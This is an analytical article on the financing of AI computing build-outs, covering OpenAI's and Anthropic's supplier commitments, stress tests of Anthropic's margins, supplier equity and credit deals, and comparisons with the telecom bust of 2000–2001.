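OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so the figures for its commitments come from suppliers' filings and company announcements. AIStockWire finds no cancellation terms for $688 billion of the $730.4 billion in commitments. The remaining $42.4 billion, committed to CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras, can be partly canceled.

OpenAI's commitments to Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion) seem to account for the whole $688 billion. The Amazon figure is the $248 billion of contracts that AIStockWire counts between Amazon and the two labs, minus Anthropic's $110 billion minimum.

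The missing terms matter more than the total, some of which OpenAI has already spent. If OpenAI can leave the Oracle contract early, Oracle bears much of the risk of a fall in demand. If it can't, OpenAI's shareholders lose money first, but Oracle could still go unpaid if they stopped funding OpenAI.

Anthropic's operations produced $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, so its customers were paying its running costs. OpenAI has operating losses, so investors must cover part of its computing bill. If investors lost confidence, OpenAI could be unable to pay its suppliers even if no users left.

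### A price cut and a growing bill

Anthropic's second quarter of 2026 is a useful starting point for a stress test because the company made a profit. Revenue was $11.6 billion and computing cost $5.6 billion, or $2.07 of revenue per dollar spent on computing. Operating profit was about $1.0 billion, which implies about $5.0 billion in other costs.

If competitors cut their prices by 30% and Anthropic had to match them to keep its customers, its revenue would fall from $11.6 billion to $8.1 billion, assuming use stayed the same. The computing bill wouldn't change, so revenue per dollar of computing would drop to $1.45, and the profit would become a loss of $2.5 billion.

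Anthropic's computing costs also rise as new capacity arrives under contracts it has already signed, and they reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter. The $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027 averages $17.5 billion a quarter, though some of that may pay for assets whose cost Anthropic would record in later years.

| Per quarter, $ billion | Revenue | Computing | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
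|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.07 | +1.0 |
| Prices fall 30% | 8.1 | 5.6 | $1.45 | −2.5 |
| Computing also rises to its third-quarter level | 8.1 | 9.9 | $0.82 | −6.8 |
| Computing rises to the contracted average | 8.1 | 17.5 | $0.47 | −14.4 |

In the last row, Anthropic would be roughly where it was in early 2025, when Parekh says it spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue. Its quarterly computing bill was less than $1 billion then, so investors could easily cover the shortfall.

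At a loss of $14.4 billion a quarter, Anthropic would use about $57 billion in cash in a year. If revenue and other costs then stayed level while the contracted payments rose to $116 billion a year, the annual loss would be about $104 billion. Its cash, including the $81.3 billion from the share sale, would run out in the spring of 2029, but payments would still be due into the 2040s. The suppliers would then begin to lose money, although they would probably have agreed to easier terms before that.

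This is a very harsh test, because Anthropic has already grown well past its second-quarter revenue. Its October run-rate is about $20 billion a quarter, and it needs $22.5 billion to cover $17.5 billion of computing and $5.0 billion of other costs. Without a price cut, revenue would have to grow only 11%. With a 30% price cut, customers would have to use about 59% more than in October. They might if cheaper tokens led them to try new tasks, but price cuts that only stop customers from leaving wouldn't produce that increase. Other costs will also exceed $5.0 billion if the company keeps hiring.

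The third quarter was a mild version of this stress. Computing costs grew 77%, much faster than revenue, so revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Long contracts avoid the extra cost of short-term computing but make the bill harder to reduce later. The more a lab protects itself against a shortage of chips, the more exposed it is to a shortage of customers, and vice versa.

### How Anthropic's suppliers finance it

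Google and Amazon sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it and have agreed to provide more money. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10.0 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and may provide another $20 billion by the end of 2030. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of shares and may provide another $15 billion. Amazon had already invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through notes that convert into shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

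The conditions on this money determine whether it would help in a downturn. Google's further financing depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can delay the money if Anthropic misses its targets, so it would be hardest to get when Anthropic was losing customers. Amazon releases its financing in $5 billion steps as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones, so its money could keep arriving while demand fell.

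Even if Google and Amazon pay Anthropic in full, their money would cover only about 25% of the minimum it owes each company. Google's share is $30 billion against a minimum of $121.3 billion, and Amazon's is $28 billion. Customers or other investors have to supply the rest.

Amazon has more to lose on paper from its stake in Anthropic than from the contract. It values the stake at $238.7 billion, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend. If that value halved, Amazon would lose $119 billion, although most of this would be past gains rather than cash it had invested. The valuation is also uncertain, since on September 30 Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion.

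Broadcom's financing is closer to ordinary credit. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic cover up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes that it repays later. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued during a breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic covered $10 billion of rent this way at 9% and repaid it after five years (a term chosen for illustration), it would owe about $15.6 billion. The notes would help Anthropic through a temporary shortage of cash, but if the shortage lasted, the accumulated interest would make it worse.

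Broadcom also carries risk on chips that other investors have paid for. A separate company bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips lost most of their value, Broadcom could have to cover most of the loss.

### Nvidia and AMD's deals with OpenAI

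In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The letter was not binding, and the companies did not carry it out as announced. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round, with $30 billion from Nvidia, $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The next month, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia would probably not invest the full $100 billion.

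Under the original plan, Nvidia's $100 billion investment would have covered only a quarter of its potential revenue from the 10 gigawatts. Nvidia puts its potential revenue from Vera Rubin at $40 billion per gigawatt, or $400 billion in total.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, offers large customers its own shares in exchange for buying its chips. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave it warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrants cover up to 160 million shares, then about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the first group of warrants when the first gigawatt ships and the rest as its purchases grow, provided AMD's share price also reaches a series of targets. The last target is $600, when all the shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD made a very similar agreement with Meta in February 2026.

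The warrants are effectively a discount that AMD's shareholders pay for, and US accounting rules treat them that way. A company that gives a customer shares in return for purchases subtracts the shares' value on the day of the grant from its revenue. If OpenAI bought $100 billion of chips and earned warrants worth $20 billion at the grant (both amounts invented), AMD would record $80 billion of sales. AMD doesn't lend OpenAI money, so it has no loan to lose if OpenAI fails, but it may have expanded production for a customer that stops buying.

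### Circular demand or ordinary investment

Critics call these deals circular because a supplier's money can come back to it as revenue. Suppose Nvidia invests $30 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI spends it all on rented computing, and the cloud companies use it all to buy Nvidia systems. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, those systems cost about $7.5 billion to make. If nobody else would have bought them, Nvidia has in effect acquired a $30 billion stake for about $7.5 billion. Investors might also value Nvidia more highly because of the extra sales, which would make it easier for the company to finance more customers.

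During a shortage, however, another customer would have bought the same systems. The investment then adds nothing to Nvidia's sales, and the stake costs Nvidia the full $30 billion, like any ordinary investment, although it may still help Nvidia choose which labs survive. The deal would become more circular if chips became plentiful and Nvidia needed to support demand. Suppliers' behavior when they have unsold stock will therefore be more revealing than the deals they signed in 2025 and 2026.

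Anthropic's accounts support the view that Google and Amazon's funding is ordinary investment. The $23 billion they put in through these notes and shares is about a sixth of the $141 billion Anthropic has raised, and Anthropic's operations produce cash. Neither supplier can easily force it to buy more than it needs. Most of their shares carry no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%.

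The concern is more serious for OpenAI, because it couldn't pay all its bills without new investment. But only a small part of its revenue has come from its own investors. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that payments from Microsoft and SoftBank made up about 9% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Money flows mainly from OpenAI to its suppliers, so its investors carry a large risk.

AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), a machine-written news summary, says that Nvidia plans to be more selective about AI financing deals. Nvidia may think the deals have become too risky, or labs that can raise money from the public may just need its money less.

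### The SEC's investigation of Nvidia

According to the same summary, the SEC is investigating Nvidia's accounting practices. The summary doesn't specify which practices, so the investigation is not evidence that Nvidia's investments in customers have inflated its sales. The summary also reports that Nvidia changed how it divides revenue by region, from customers' billing addresses to the locations of their headquarters, but doesn't link this change to the investigation.

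The SEC's investigation would matter here if it concerned whether Nvidia's investments are hidden discounts. Suppose Nvidia paid $30 billion for shares worth $20 billion, and the other $10 billion was a reward for buying chips. Under the rule that applies to AMD's warrants, Nvidia would generally have to subtract the $10 billion from its revenue. It would have nothing to subtract if it had paid the same price as independent investors. An investigation of how Nvidia reports revenue by region, by contrast, could lead to a correction without changing total sales.

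### Lucent, Nortel and Cisco

Telecom equipment makers also financed their customers during the boom that ended in 2000 and 2001. Lucent, then the largest American maker, had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to its customers by the end of 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. The Canadian company Nortel had committed about $3.1 billion, or a tenth of its annual sales. Many of the borrowers were new network companies that could repay only if traffic grew as fast as they had promised.

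Lucent's dealings with one of them, Winstar, are an example of circular demand. Lucent agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion to build its network. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend any more. The courts found that Lucent used its control over Winstar to make Winstar buy equipment before it was needed, which helped Lucent meet its quarterly sales targets. In 2009 an appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before it failed. Anthropic's published contracts don't give any supplier that much control.

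Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI equals about 6% of a year's sales at its October rate, much less than Lucent's loans, which equaled a quarter of a year's sales. But Nvidia has other obligations to its customers. Its total commitments of $540 billion exceed its supply commitments by $150 billion, nearly a third of a year's sales. That $150 billion is comparable to Lucent's loans only if most of it is financial support, and some of it may be ordinary contracts.

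Cisco, which made equipment for internet traffic, had lent less relative to its sales but still suffered when its customers stopped buying. Its sales fell 30%, from $6.7 billion in the three months to January 2001 to $4.7 billion in the next three. It also took a charge of about $2.2 billion for excess stock, because it had ordered parts for growth that didn't come. Cisco has made a profit in most years since, but its shares did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025. Refusing to finance weak customers would therefore protect Nvidia from bad debts but not from a fall in orders. A 30% fall from the October quarter would return Nvidia's quarterly sales to about $81 billion, their level six months earlier.

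Companies that owned the networks did worse. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting to a huge accounting fraud. Their shareholders lost nearly everything, and their lenders lost a large part of what they were owed. The cables still worked, and new owners could run them without needing to recover the original construction cost. A Singapore company bought control of Global Crossing for $250 million.

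Internet companies benefited from the cheap network capacity. Google bought unused fiber, YouTube started in 2005, and Netflix began streaming in 2007. They paid much less for bandwidth than the network builders had hoped to charge, so telecom investors in effect subsidized the end-product makers of the following decade.

### What differs in the AI build-out

| | Telecom boom | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
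| Use of capacity | Most new fiber sat unused | Cloud companies are short of chips |
| Suppliers' support | Mostly loans and guarantees | Mostly shares, with some credit and guarantees |
| Builders | Many new companies with heavy debts | Mostly hyperscalers with other profits, plus indebted neoclouds |
| Customers | Many network companies | Two labs hold 89% of the contract value AIStockWire counts |
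| Life of the main equipment | Decades for fiber | About five or six years for chips |

The first three differences make a collapse like the one in 2001 less likely or less damaging. Paying customers are using the chips now, and a supplier that owns shares can't push a struggling lab into bankruptcy over a missed payment. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft could absorb losses that would ruin a neocloud, although Amazon's and Alphabet's free cash flow is already negative. But the shortage doesn't show that demand will match the capacity due in 2028.

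The AI industry is more fragile than telecom was because its customers are more concentrated. When one telecom network failed, a supplier could still sell to others. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would lose the only large AI contract that AIStockWire lists for it. Oracle would then offer that capacity to other customers, which would lower the rents every cloud company could charge.

Chips have a shorter useful life than fiber, which changes who could benefit after a crash. Fiber laid in 2000 was still useful when Netflix began streaming, but a chip installed in 2026 will be near the end of its expected life by 2032. The buyers of a failed data center would get cheap computing for a few years, along with buildings and power connections that last much longer. To benefit as the internet companies did, application companies would need products ready when the cheap chips came on the market, since they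 couldn't wait seven years to use them.
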